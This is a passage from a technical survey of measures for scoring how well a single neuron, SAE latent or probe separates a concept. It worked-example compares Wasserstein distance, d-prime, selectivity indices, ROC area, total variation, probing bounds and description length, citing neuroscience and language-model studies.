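*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) and *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* also apply the index to artificial units with graded activations. For such units, mean activation replaces firing rate. With sports and other stories equally common, the example unit's mean activations are 1.4 and 0.1, and the index is 0.65 bits per unit of activation. If its rare activation of 10 were 2 instead, the index would fall to 0.41, whereas KL, Jensen–Shannon and mutual information would not change.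 Doubling every activation leaves the index unchanged, but stretching the scale unevenly can change it. The index is also undefined for a unit whose mean activation on some concept is negative, which rules out many ordinary neurons and most projections onto a direction.

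## Wasserstein distance, d-prime and differences of means

KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and mutual information don't depend on how large a unit's activations are. Other scores are calculated from the activation values. The simplest is the difference of means. The example unit averages 1.4 on sports stories and 0.1 on all others, a difference of 1.3. Wasserstein distance also accounts for differences in the shape of the two distributions, and d-prime measures the difference of means relative to the unit's variability.

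### The area between two curves

A cumulative distribution gives, for every value *x*, the share of inputs on which the unit's activation is at most *x*. Write *F_P* for the curve on sports stories and *F_Q* for the curve on the others. In one dimension, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between them:

W₁(*P*, *Q*) = ∫ |*F_P*(*x*) − *F_Q*(*x*)| d*x*

For the example unit, 50% of sports stories and 90% of other stories are at 0, so the curves are 0.4 apart between 0 and 1. They are 0.1 apart between 1 and 10. The area between them is (0.4 × 1) + (0.1 × 9) = 1.3.

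The distance is also the least effort needed to move one distribution onto the other, where effort is the amount moved times how far it moves. *Feature Selection via Maximizing Distances between Class Conditional Distributions* (2024) uses this physical interpretation to motivate the distance. Turning the example unit's contrast distribution into its sports distribution requires moving 0.4 of the inputs from 0 to 1 and 0.1 of them from 1 to 10. The total effort is again 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3.

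The result equals the difference of means because the curves don't cross. The difference of means is the same integral without the absolute value, ∫ (*F_Q* − *F_P*) d*x*, so the two agree whenever the unit is at least as likely to exceed any given cutoff on sports stories as on others. The distributions may still overlap heavily, as they do here. A latent meets this condition if it fires more often on the concept than elsewhere and tends to fire at least as strongly when it does, which is probably true of many SAE latents. For these latents, Wasserstein distance gives the same score as the difference of means, which is simpler to compute.

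The Wasserstein distance and the difference of means differ when the cumulative distribution curves cross. The unit from the previous section is always 1 on sports stories and either 0 or 2 on others. If 0 and 2 are equally common, both means are 1, so their difference is 0. The Wasserstein distance is 1, because every activation has to move by 1 to turn one distribution into the other.

Wasserstein distance can detect this because it equals the largest difference of means you can get by first applying to the activation a function whose slope is never steeper than 1. For the unit just described, that function is the distance from 1, which maps sports stories to 0 and all others to 1. For the example unit, leaving the activation unchanged gives the largest difference.

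Wasserstein distance also keeps growing once two distributions no longer overlap. If one unit's activation jumps from 0 to 1 between concepts and another's jumps from 0 to 1,000, both get the same Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 1,000. This is useful for measuring the margin, for instance how far, on average, an edit would have to move a unit's activations on sports stories to make them look like its activations on other stories.

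### A distance in activation units

However, the distance is in the unit's own scale, which is often arbitrary, so doubling every activation doubles the distance. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) projects Reddit posts onto directions for moral concepts and compares posts that have a label with posts that don't. The scale of the projections varies by orders of magnitude between model families and layers, so for comparisons across models the study divides each distance by the pooled standard deviation within the two groups.

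If units differ in scale, we have to divide by something, but the choice of divisor can reverse their ranking. The table compares the example unit with the steadier one used earlier to test KL floors, which is 1 on 80% of sports stories and 10% of others, and 0 otherwise. Both groups of stories have equal weight. For the last row, each activation is replaced by the share of stories with a lower activation plus half the share with the same activation.

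| Rescaling | Example unit | Steadier unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Divided by the standard deviation within groups | 0.63 | 1.98 |
| Divided by the interquartile range of all stories | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Activations replaced by ranks | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Using the standard deviation lowers the example unit's score because of its occasional 10, while the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) is unaffected by it. Ranks keep the order of the activations but discard the gaps between them, which are the reason for choosing Wasserstein distance over a score such as the ROC area.

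Each divisor also has a case in which it fails. The interquartile range is 0 for any latent that is inactive on more than three quarters of inputs, and nearly all latents are in ordinary text. The standard deviation within groups is 0 for a unit that is always 0 without the concept and always 1 with it, so this perfect detector gets an infinite score. Using the standard deviation of all stories together avoids the infinity, but a wide gap between the groups also increases that divisor. When the groups are weighted equally, the score can't exceed 2, so it saturates much as Jensen–Shannon divergence does.

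*Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) avoids the problem by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the greatest vertical gap between the two curves instead of the area between them. It lies between 0 and 1 on any scale, and is 0.4 for the example unit. In that study, which measured the separability of whole datasets, the KS statistic fell over a wider range than a normalised Wasserstein distance as the classes became harder to separate. But the KS statistic does not measure how far apart the activations are, so it stays at 1 once they no longer overlap.

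### Wasserstein distance between concepts is rare

Few studies measure the Wasserstein distance between a unit's activations with and without a concept. *CLIP-QDA* (2023) makes a similar comparison in an image classifier that relies on scores for named concepts, comparing the scores in two image classes. It uses Wasserstein-2, a version that squares the distances moved and has a simple formula for Gaussians. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a Wasserstein distance to clusters of whole activation patterns in a navigating agent, and finds that the clusters that precede two different routes move apart as the agent learns to use a shortcut. Neuroscientists mostly use the distance for another purpose. *Robust and consistent measures of pattern separation based on information theory* uses it to compare the spike times in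 two recordings, which measures how far apart two responses are, not how a cell's responses differ between stimuli.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive use of Wasserstein distance on single units. Its SAE multiplies latents as well as adding them when it rebuilds activations, so latents for "star" and "coffee" can together produce "Starbucks". Koromilas and colleagues compared it with standard SAEs on four language models, three ways of enforcing sparsity and six text classification tasks. The Wasserstein distance between classes was larger for PolySAE in all 72 comparisons, usually two to ten times as large, and they conclude that its latents separate the classes better.

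The distances alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose we multiplied every latent in the new SAE by 10, then divided the weights on single latents by 10, those on pairs by 100 and those on triples by 1,000. The same latents would be active and the output would be identical, but every Wasserstein distance would be ten times as large. Koromilas and colleagues don't describe any rescaling that would rule this out.

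Their own results show that the raw distance is a poor basis for comparing models. They also trained a classifier on one latent per task and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. On EuroParl, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, one standard SAE for GPT-2 Small had a distance of 0.019 and an F1 of 68%. The corresponding SAE for Pythia-410M had a distance of 0.002 but an F1 of 96%.

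F1 is better evidence for the new design than the distances are, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the latents in this way. It improved in 65 of the 72 comparisons, by about 8% on average. In the other seven, the distance grew while F1 fell. The worst case was a sentiment task on Gemma-2-2B, where the distance rose from 0.0028 to 0.0102 and F1 dropped from 71% to 56%.

### d-prime

A difference of 1.3 is tiny for a unit whose activation routinely swings by 20 and huge for one that seldom moves by 0.1. The usual correction in neuroscience is d-prime, the difference of means in standard deviations:

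d′ = (μ_P − μ_Q) / σ

Jahans-Price, Gorochowski and colleagues (2014), in *Computational modeling and analysis of hippocampal-prefrontal information coding*, used d′ to measure how well single neurons distinguish left turns from right turns in rats running a maze. They note that d′ assumes the firing rates in both conditions are roughly Gaussian with the same variance. Multiplying all activations by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves d′ unchanged.

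If the variances differ, there is no single σ, and papers compute d′ in different ways. The example unit has a standard deviation of 2.9 on sports stories and 0.3 on others. *Population encoding of observed and actual somatosensations* averages the two variances and takes the square root, which gives a d′ of 0.63. *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* averages the standard deviations instead, which gives 0.81. Logerot, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain*, use a formula that always gives √2 times the averaged-variance result, here 0.89.

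Jahans-Price and colleagues subtract each condition's mean and then pool the deviations, so the condition with more trials counts for more. This again gives 0.63 when half the stories are about sports, but it gives 3.1 when only one in a hundred is. A "d-prime of 2" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

When the cumulative curves don't cross, d′ is the Wasserstein distance divided by the same σ. When they do cross, the Wasserstein distance is larger than the difference of means. Both are quick to compute, and if they differ, the concept changes the distribution's shape rather than only shifting it.

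### Selectivity indices built from means

Many neuroscientists describe selectivity with indices that leave out variability. A common one divides the difference between two mean responses by their sum. With many stimuli, researchers can use the largest and smallest means: (max − min)/(max + min). The example unit scores 1.3/1.5 = 0.87. *Generalizable knowledge outweighs incidental details in prefrontal ensemble code over time* uses the two-condition version to measure the size of a difference in firing and mutual information to measure its consistency across trials.

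Other versions give quite different numbers for the same two means. Logerot and colleagues divide one response by the sum of both, which gives the example unit 0.93. *Feature contamination* (2024), a study of artificial networks, takes the difference between the highest class mean and the average over all classes, including the highest, and divides it by their sum, which gives the example unit only 0.30. But when no mean is negative, this index cannot exceed (*C* − 1)/(*C* + 1) for *C* classes, which is 0.33 for two classes and 0.82 for ten, so a score of 0.30 is near the maximum with two classes but well below it with ten.

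These indices assume that responses are never negative and that zero means no response. Adding 10 to all of the example unit's activations would cut its difference-over-sum index from 0.87 to 0.06 but leave d′ unchanged. Firing rates meet the assumption until researchers subtract the cell's spontaneous rate. Logerot and colleagues subtract this rate, and their response strengths range from −3.58 to 41.37 spikes per second. A cell with a strength of 3 for one song and −2 for another would get an index of 3 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. Projections onto a direction in a language model are negative about as often as positive, so the indices suit them poorly.

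Leaving out variability can also change which recordings look most selective. Bougou and colleagues computed d′ and a selectivity index that ignores variability for four electrode arrays in human visual cortex. The index runs from 0 for a site that responds equally to all 54 images to 1 for a site that responds to only one. The array with the highest median index, 0.86, had a median d′ of 1.98. Another array had a median index of 0.70 but the highest median d′, 2.73. Its sites responded to more of the images, but their responses to preferred and other images evidently differed more reliably from trial to trial.

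### Converting d-prime when activations are Gaussian

If both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance, d′ determines every other score. The KL divergence is d′²/2 nats in either direction (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The ROC area is the probability that an activation drawn from the distribution with the higher mean exceeds one drawn from the other. In units of the shared standard deviation, the difference between the two activations is Gaussian with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so this probability is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The best cutoff is halfway between the means, d′/2 standard deviations from each, so it gives a balanced accuracy of Φ(d′/2).

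| d′ | KL (nats) | Jensen–Shannon (bits) | ROC area | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The table helps to judge published thresholds. Logerot and colleagues count a cell as preferring one song if its d′ exceeds 2, which is equivalent to 1.41 under the averaged-variance formula. At that threshold, a cell with Gaussian responses would have a ROC area of 0.84 and a best balanced accuracy of 0.76. This is a clear preference, but about a quarter of single trials would still be misclassified.

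The conversions can mislead when a unit's activations are not Gaussian. The example unit has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.161 bits, the same as a Gaussian unit with a d′ of 1, but its actual d′ is 0.63. The formulas above convert a d′ of 0.63 to a ROC area of 0.67 and a best balanced accuracy of 0.62, while the true values are 0.705 and 0.70. d′ understates how well this unit separates the concept because the rare activation of 10 adds much more to the standard deviation than to the mean.

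### Dense neurons are roughly Gaussian and sparse latents are not

How far the conversions apply to language models depends on the kind of unit. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden-state neurons of Llama-3.2-3B on five text datasets, separately for each concept. Average skewness, which is 0 for a Gaussian, was within 0.007 of 0 on every dataset. Average kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, ranged from 3.2 to 4.0, against 3 for a Gaussian. They also standardised each neuron's activations and counted the neuron as practically normal if its cumulative distribution stayed within 0.1 of the Gaussian one. About 91% of neurons passed on DBpedia, which covers encyclopedia topics, and more than 99.8% passed on each of the other datasets.

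This is good evidence about the bulk of the activations and weaker evidence about their tails. Skewness averaged over neurons can be near 0 because positive and negative values cancel. The 0.1 tolerance is also loose enough that a neuron would pass if it were Gaussian on 99% of inputs and ten standard deviations from the Gaussian's mean on the other 1%. But such a neuron would have a kurtosis of about 25, so only a few neurons can be like this given the reported averages. For most dense neurons, d′ and the table should be a fair first approximation.

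The conversions also require the variance to be the same for every concept, which Haider and colleagues didn't test. Their method doesn't need equal variances, because it assigns each concept a range of activations around its mean, with a width proportional to its standard deviation, and edits the neuron only within that range.

Fereidouni and colleagues also describe the activations of SAE latents as approximately Gaussian. This can be true only of the nonzero activations. In the SAEs that Koromilas and colleagues trained, 64 of 16,384 latents (0.4%) are active on each token. A latent that is active on 0.4% of tokens, always at the same strength, has a skewness of about 16 and a kurtosis of about 250 over all tokens. Its cumulative distribution differs from the Gaussian one by up to 0.52, five times the tolerance that Haider and colleagues allow.

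Formulas that assume Gaussians can be very inaccurate for such units. *CoSeP* (2025), a method for removing redundant parts of image classifiers, summarises each unit's activations in a class by their mean and standard deviation and treats them as Gaussian. It then computes the Bhattacharyya distance, which is based on an overlap that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. For the example unit, the Gaussian formula gives an overlap of 0.43, but the true overlap (the sum of √(*P*(*x*)*Q*(*x*)) over the three activations) is 0.87. The Gaussian result is too low because the formula treats the large difference in standard deviation as a difference between two bell curves, although most of the stories in both groups have an activation of exactly 0.

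### A unit that changes only its spread

A concept can also change the spread of a unit's activations without changing their mean. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with mean 0, and the concept raises their standard deviation from 1 to 3. Strong activations of either sign then become more common.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, d′ | 0 |
| ROC area | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.60 |
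| KL, absent to present | 0.65 nats |
| KL, present to absent | 2.90 nats |
| Best balanced accuracy, one cutoff | 0.62 |
| Best balanced accuracy, any rule | 0.74 |

By d′ or the ROC area, this unit does not separate concept inputs from contrast inputs at all. But a classifier that reports the concept whenever the activation is more than 1.57 away from 0, in either direction, is right on 88% of contrast inputs and 60% of concept inputs, or 74% on average. A single cutoff at 1.57 misses the strong negative activations and averages only 62%. The two KL values differ so much because typical activations of the wide distribution, such as 4, can be extremely rare under the narrow one, while all typical activations of the narrow distribution are also common under the wide one.

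The Wasserstein distance of 1.60 is exactly the difference between the mean absolute activations, 2.39 with the concept and 0.80 without it. The absolute value function has a slope of at most 1 and turns the change in spread into a change in mean. But a unit whose activations all shift by 1.60 has the same Wasserstein distance, so the score can't distinguish a shift from a change in spread.

*Tracing Moral Foundations* and *CLIP-QDA* both use signed versions of the distance to show the direction of a change. The sign comes from the difference of means, and here the true means are equal, so in a sample, random error would decide whether the unit scored about +1.60 or −1.60. Whether such a unit counts as representing the concept depends on how later layers respond to it. A layer that responds to the unit's magnitude could use it, but one that responds to its sign would get no information about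 the concept.

### "Wasserstein neurons" are about something else

The best-known use of Wasserstein distance on single neurons compares each neuron's outputs with a Gaussian and doesn't involve concepts. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) collected each neuron's outputs over ordinary text, standardised them to mean 0 and variance 1, and measured their Wasserstein distance to a standard Gaussian. In Llama-2-7B, the distance was 0.050 for a randomly chosen neuron and 0.524 for a highly irregular one. They called the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons.

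In Llama-3-8B, zeroing many of the incoming weights of the 3% of neurons with the largest Wasserstein distances hurt performance more than doing the same to a random 3%, or to the 3% with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. Sawmya and colleagues also found that the distance correlates with how often a neuron gives very different outputs for similar inputs.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, linked the neurons to grammar. In three language models, they took the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest distances and set any negative value to zero before the neuron's activation function. Accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply. To worsen general text prediction by the same amount, they had to treat roughly 20% to 50% of the most Gaussian neurons this way, and the models' grammar then stayed largely intact.

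The distance to a Gaussian is computed without concept labels, so it doesn't measure how well a neuron separates concepts. Consider a neuron that is −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the other half. Its distance to a Gaussian is 0.535, slightly more than that of the irregular neuron in Llama-2-7B. The distance is the same whether the +1 inputs are exactly the sports stories, which would make the neuron a perfect sports detector, or half of the sports stories and half of the others, in which case the neuron carries no information about sports.

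A low value is no more informative than a high one. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a standard Gaussian on 99.9% of inputs and is always 5 on the remaining 0.1%, which all share some rare concept. The neuron separates that concept almost perfectly, but its distance to a Gaussian is below 0.02, less than that of the randomly chosen neuron. For SAE latents, the measure mostly reflects sparsity. A latent active on 0.4% of tokens, always at the same strength, has a distance of about 0.84 whatever it responds to.

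## Classification accuracy, ROC area and probes

We can score a unit by how often someone who sees only its activation could correctly guess whether the concept is present. This score is more practical than bits of evidence or a distance between activations.

### The best possible guess from one unit

For the example unit, the best rule is to guess "sports" whenever the unit is active. This is right for 50% of sports stories and 90% of other stories, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.70. (Plain accuracy would depend on the base rate. If one story in a hundred were about sports, never guessing "sports" would be 99% accurate.)

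No other rule does better. Any rule amounts to a set *A* of activations that lead to the guess "sports". It is right on a share *P*(*A*) of sports stories and a share 1 − *Q*(*A*) of the others, so its balanced accuracy is

½[*P*(*A*) + 1 − *Q*(*A*)] = ½ + ½[*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)]

The difference *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) is largest when *A* contains every activation that is more likely on sports stories than on others, here 1 and 10. This largest difference is the total variation distance:

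TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₓ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

For the example unit, the total variation distance is ½(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4. The best possible balanced accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance, which gives 0.70 again. The minimum error is therefore 30%, well below the 42% upper limit that Lin's bound gives from the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The overlap coefficient is the sum, over all activations, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 − TV, so it contains the same information as TV. For the example unit, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6.

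The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is total variation with the rule restricted to a single cutoff. The two are equal for the example unit. For the unit that is always 1 on sports stories and equally often 0 or 2 on others, total variation is 1 but the KS statistic is only 0.5, because the best single cutoff gets half of the other stories wrong.

Total variation depends on which concept an activation favours but not on how strongly, so activations of 1 and 10 count the same. Reducing the example unit to on and off therefore leaves its total variation at 0.4, although it lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The difference between a 1 and a 10 would matter for a detector that must avoid false alarms.

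### ROC area depends only on ranks

If we pick one sports story and one other story at random, the example unit is more active on the sports story 46% of the time, less active 5% of the time, and equally active 49% of the time. Ties count as half, so the unit's ROC area is 0.46 + 0.49/2 = 0.705.

ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of concept inputs at or above each cutoff against the share of contrast inputs at or above it. The area under this curve equals the probability just computed, so the score summarises all cutoffs instead of only the best one.

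The ROC area depends only on the order of the activations, so it stays at 0.705 if the rare 10 becomes a 2 or ten million. If the 10 becomes a 1, the area falls only to 0.70, because the change affects only the 1% of pairs that compare a 10 with a 1.

An ROC area of 0 is as informative as an area of 1, since it means the unit is always less active on the concept than on other inputs. The area can be 0.5 even when the unit separates the concept perfectly, as it is for the unit whose activation is 1 on sports stories and 0 or 2 on others.

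ROC area is still popular for continuous activations, partly because it needs no bins. Total variation needs them because, when every activation in a sample is slightly different, each value occurs in only one of the two groups, so the raw frequencies would give a total variation of 1 for any unit.

### ROC area in neuroscience

Neuroscientists often rescale the ROC area to 2 × (area − 0.5), so that it runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no preference. The example unit has an index of 0.41. Pho, Goard and colleagues (2018) used this index in *Task-dependent representations of stimulus and choice in mouse parietal cortex*, a study of mice that had learned to lick for one moving pattern of stripes and to hold back for another. To test whether a neuron's index could be due to chance, they shuffled the trial labels 2,000 times and recomputed the index each time. They counted the neuron as selective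 if its true index lay outside the middle 95% of the shuffled values.

Among neurons that responded during the task, 92% in the primary visual cortex and almost as many in the posterior parietal cortex were selective while the mice performed it. When the mice only watched the patterns, the shares were 85% and 42%. A neuron can count as selective with only a weak preference. At the study's average of 94 trials per pattern, an index of about 0.17, equivalent to a ROC area of just 0.58, would be significant.

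Pho and colleagues also used the index to separate two concepts that usually occur together. On correct trials the mouse licks for the target pattern and only for that pattern, so a neuron that responds to the target looks the same as one that prepares a lick. Trials with mistakes break the link:

| Comparison | What differs | Visual cortex | Parietal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct licks and mistaken licks | the pattern | 0.61 | 0.35 |
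| Mistaken licks and correct refusals | the lick | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The numbers are average indices for neurons that preferred the target. Visual neurons responded to the pattern alone, while parietal neurons also responded to the coming lick. The team then swapped the rewards and retrained some of the mice. Most visual neurons (74%) still preferred the same pattern, but most parietal neurons (67%) switched to the newly rewarded one. A high index on correct trials alone would have supported the wrong description of these parietal neurons.

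The index is still in use. In *Transient feedforward communication between somatosensory and premotor cortex supports goal-directed behavior*, Ranjbar-Slamloo and Kamigaki (2026) computed it for neurons in mice that felt a puff of air on the left or right whiskers, with 250 random resamples per neuron. In the median recording session, 29% of neurons in the somatosensory cortex were selective within a tenth of a second. The study did not correct for testing many neurons, so about 5% would have passed by chance.

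Other groups leave the ROC area on its original scale. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (Cao, Ammari and colleagues, 2025) defines a selectivity index for which 1 means a neuron is active only when a mouse sniffs a pup, 0 means it is active only for another stimulus, and 0.5 means no preference. In the other two studies, a selectivity index of 0.5 instead corresponds to a ROC area of 0.75.

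### Selecting language neurons by overlap

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses the overlap coefficient to find neurons that respond differently to particular languages. Earlier methods counted how often a neuron's activation was positive in each language. The new method estimates the full distribution of the neuron's activation for each of seven languages and computes the overlap for every pair. It then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible.

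The method selects the neuron if this largest overlap is at most a threshold, which was 0.40 for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. At that threshold, the neuron's activation is enough to tell any language in one group from any language in the other with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.80. The example unit, with an overlap of 0.6, would fail. In Llama-3.1-8B, 3,626 of about 459,000 neurons passed, of which 2,972 set apart a single language and 654 a group of languages.

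To test the selection, the researchers replaced the activations of the neurons selected for each language with their average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, this raised the model's prediction loss in the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as doing the same to neurons chosen by an earlier method. Loss in the other languages hardly changed. Shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations had about 1% of the effect, so the size of the shift can't explain the result.

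The gain was clearest for English. About 70% of the 188 English neurons have a negative average activation on English text, so counting positive activations can't find them. For Chinese, the method found only 27 single-language neurons, and replacing their activations had almost no effect. Most of the neurons that set Chinese apart also set Japanese apart, and replacing the activations of that shared group damaged both languages. Pairwise comparisons revealed this grouping, which comparing Chinese with all other languages together would have made harder to see.

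In the same study, replacing the overlap with Jensen–Shannon divergence or the KS statistic gave nearly the same single-language neurons. Of all the neurons chosen by either the overlap or its replacement, both scores chose 95% with Jensen–Shannon, 99% with KS and 47% with Wasserstein distance. Even after the Wasserstein selection was cut to the same size as the overlap's, its average effect on the target language was about half as large (0.62 against 1.20). The raw Wasserstein distance favours neurons with large variance.

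### From one unit to a trained probe

For one unit with three possible activations, a table of frequencies is enough to find the best rule. With a thousand units, almost every combination of activations occurs only once, so a table no longer works. Researchers instead train a probe on labelled examples. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) first passes the activations through one or more hidden layers, so it can learn more complicated rules.

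A probe's accuracy on inputs it wasn't trained on is a lower limit on the best possible accuracy, since a better probe may exist. Its probabilities also give a lower limit on mutual information. If the probe assigns probability *q*(*y*|*x*) to label *y* after reading activations *x*, its log-loss on an input with true label *y* is −log₂ *q*(*y*|*x*). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the expected loss into two parts:

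expected log-loss = *H*(*Y*|*X*) + E[KL(*p*(·|*x*)‖*q*(·|*x*))]

*H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for a reader who knows the true probabilities *p*. The KL term is the cost of using the probe's probabilities instead. Subtracting both sides from the entropy of the label gives

*H*(*Y*) − expected log-loss = *I*(*X*;*Y*) − E[KL(*p*‖*q*)] ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

because a KL divergence is never negative. The loss has to come from held-out inputs, since a probe can memorise the labels of its training inputs and reach a loss near zero on them.

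With equal weights, an ideal probe on the example unit gives "sports" a probability of 36% at an activation of 0, 80% at 1 and 100% at 10. Its log-loss is 0.839 bits, and 1 − 0.839 equals the full mutual information of 0.161 bits. A second probe gives "sports" a probability of 99% whenever the unit is active and 1% whenever it is silent. It makes the same guesses, so its accuracy is also 70%, but its log-loss is 2.00 bits. The resulting lower bound on the mutual information is −1.00 bits, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

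The gap also depends on which rules the probe can learn. A linear probe on the unit that is 1 on sports stories and 0 or 2 on others can do no better than give every story a 50% probability of being about sports. Its bound is 0 bits, while the mutual information is 1 bit. An MLP can learn that the middle value means sports, so its bound can reach the full 1 bit.

Finally, the gap depends on the amount of training data. Pimentel and colleagues compared vectors from BERT, an early language model, with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. BERT's vectors reflect both the word and its context, so in theory they can't carry less information about the word's part of speech. But in Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while the probe on fastText left only 0.23. BERT's worse result must come from the probe and its limited training data. So a layer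 or SAE with a higher bound than another may contain more information, or it may just be easier to learn from.

### How powerful should a probe be?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) warn that a powerful probe could learn the task by itself, and its accuracy would then reveal little about the model. The strongest available probe may therefore be a poor choice, even if it gives a tighter bound.

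Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also assigned each word a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which differs from the selectivity of a neuron.

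| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000-dimensional hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10-dimensional hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP's extra power added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the control. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked the layers differently. With a linear probe, the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with memorising.

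Pimentel and colleagues argued that, if the goal is to measure information, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. In their view, the best probe is the most accurate one, because it gives the tightest bound on that information. They also saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since knowing a language is partly a matter of remembering words.

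They pointed out an awkward consequence of their argument. Processing a sentence can't add information about it. If BERT also produces a different set of vectors for every sentence, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text. A perfect probe would then measure a property of the language and nothing about BERT. The same would hold for a single unit whose activation was different for every input, even if only in the tenth decimal place. Mutual information is informative about such a unit only after binning or noise has removed those tiny differences.

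Pimentel and colleagues therefore measured how much information about the label BERT's vectors add beyond the word itself, using fastText as the baseline. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages and was at most 9% of the label's entropy. For grammatical relations between words, it was positive in all eleven but never much above 12%. So high probe accuracy on parts of speech came mostly from knowing the word. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion of raw accuracy, though the two teams disagree about the remedy.

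*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which turns probing into a prompting task for the model instead of training a separate classifier, raised a different problem with control tasks. Its method reached 74% on a control task of random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. Control accuracy seems to reflect how easily the representation reveals a word's identity as well as how much the probe can memorise.

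### Charging the probe for what it has to learn

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps powerful probes but penalizes them for how much they have to learn. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression.
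2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. Its cost is the probe's log-loss on that block.
4. They retrain on everything sent and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The description length is the total number of bits. It is short when the relation between activations and labels is simple, because the probe predicts well after a few blocks. If the probe has to memorise thousands of words, it makes mistakes that add many bits until late in the process.

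On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe reached 97.5% accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 for the control task. For ELMo's input vectors, which ignore context, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one (96.3% against 93.7%), but the description length was still shorter for the real task (173 kilobits against 302). A second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results, and so did ten different probe designs.

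Description length therefore captures much of what Hewitt and Liang wanted from selectivity, without researchers having to tune the probe size by hand. Its weakness is that it depends on dataset size. The early blocks take more bits per label to encode, and in a larger dataset they make up a smaller part of the total, so the average number of bits per label falls even if the representation is the same.

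### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues conceded that a model might make information easier to extract, and called for a proper definition of this. They named one possible attempt, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The idea is to choose a family *V* of probes first, such as all linear probes, and to ask how much the activations help the best member of that family:

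*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*)

*H*_V(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest expected log-loss that any probe in the family can reach, and *H*_V(*Y*) is the lowest it can reach without the activations as input. If the family contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

The unit that is 1 on sports stories and 0 or 2 on others has no usable information for linear probes. If a later layer computes how far this unit is from 1, the new unit is 0 on sports stories and 1 on others, and a linear probe can extract the full bit from it. Processing can therefore create usable information, even though it can't create mutual information. For example, BERT's vectors may contain no more information than the text but let a simple probe use far more of it.

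Xu and colleagues tested the measure on finding which variables in a dataset depend on each other and on learning representations that hide a protected attribute, and it worked better than mutual information on both. However, the result depends on the family, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one. For a claim about a model, it is sensible to choose a family that resembles whatever processes the activations next. Linear probes are a common choice partly because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums. But a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model actually uses the information the probe can read.

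### Control tasks since then

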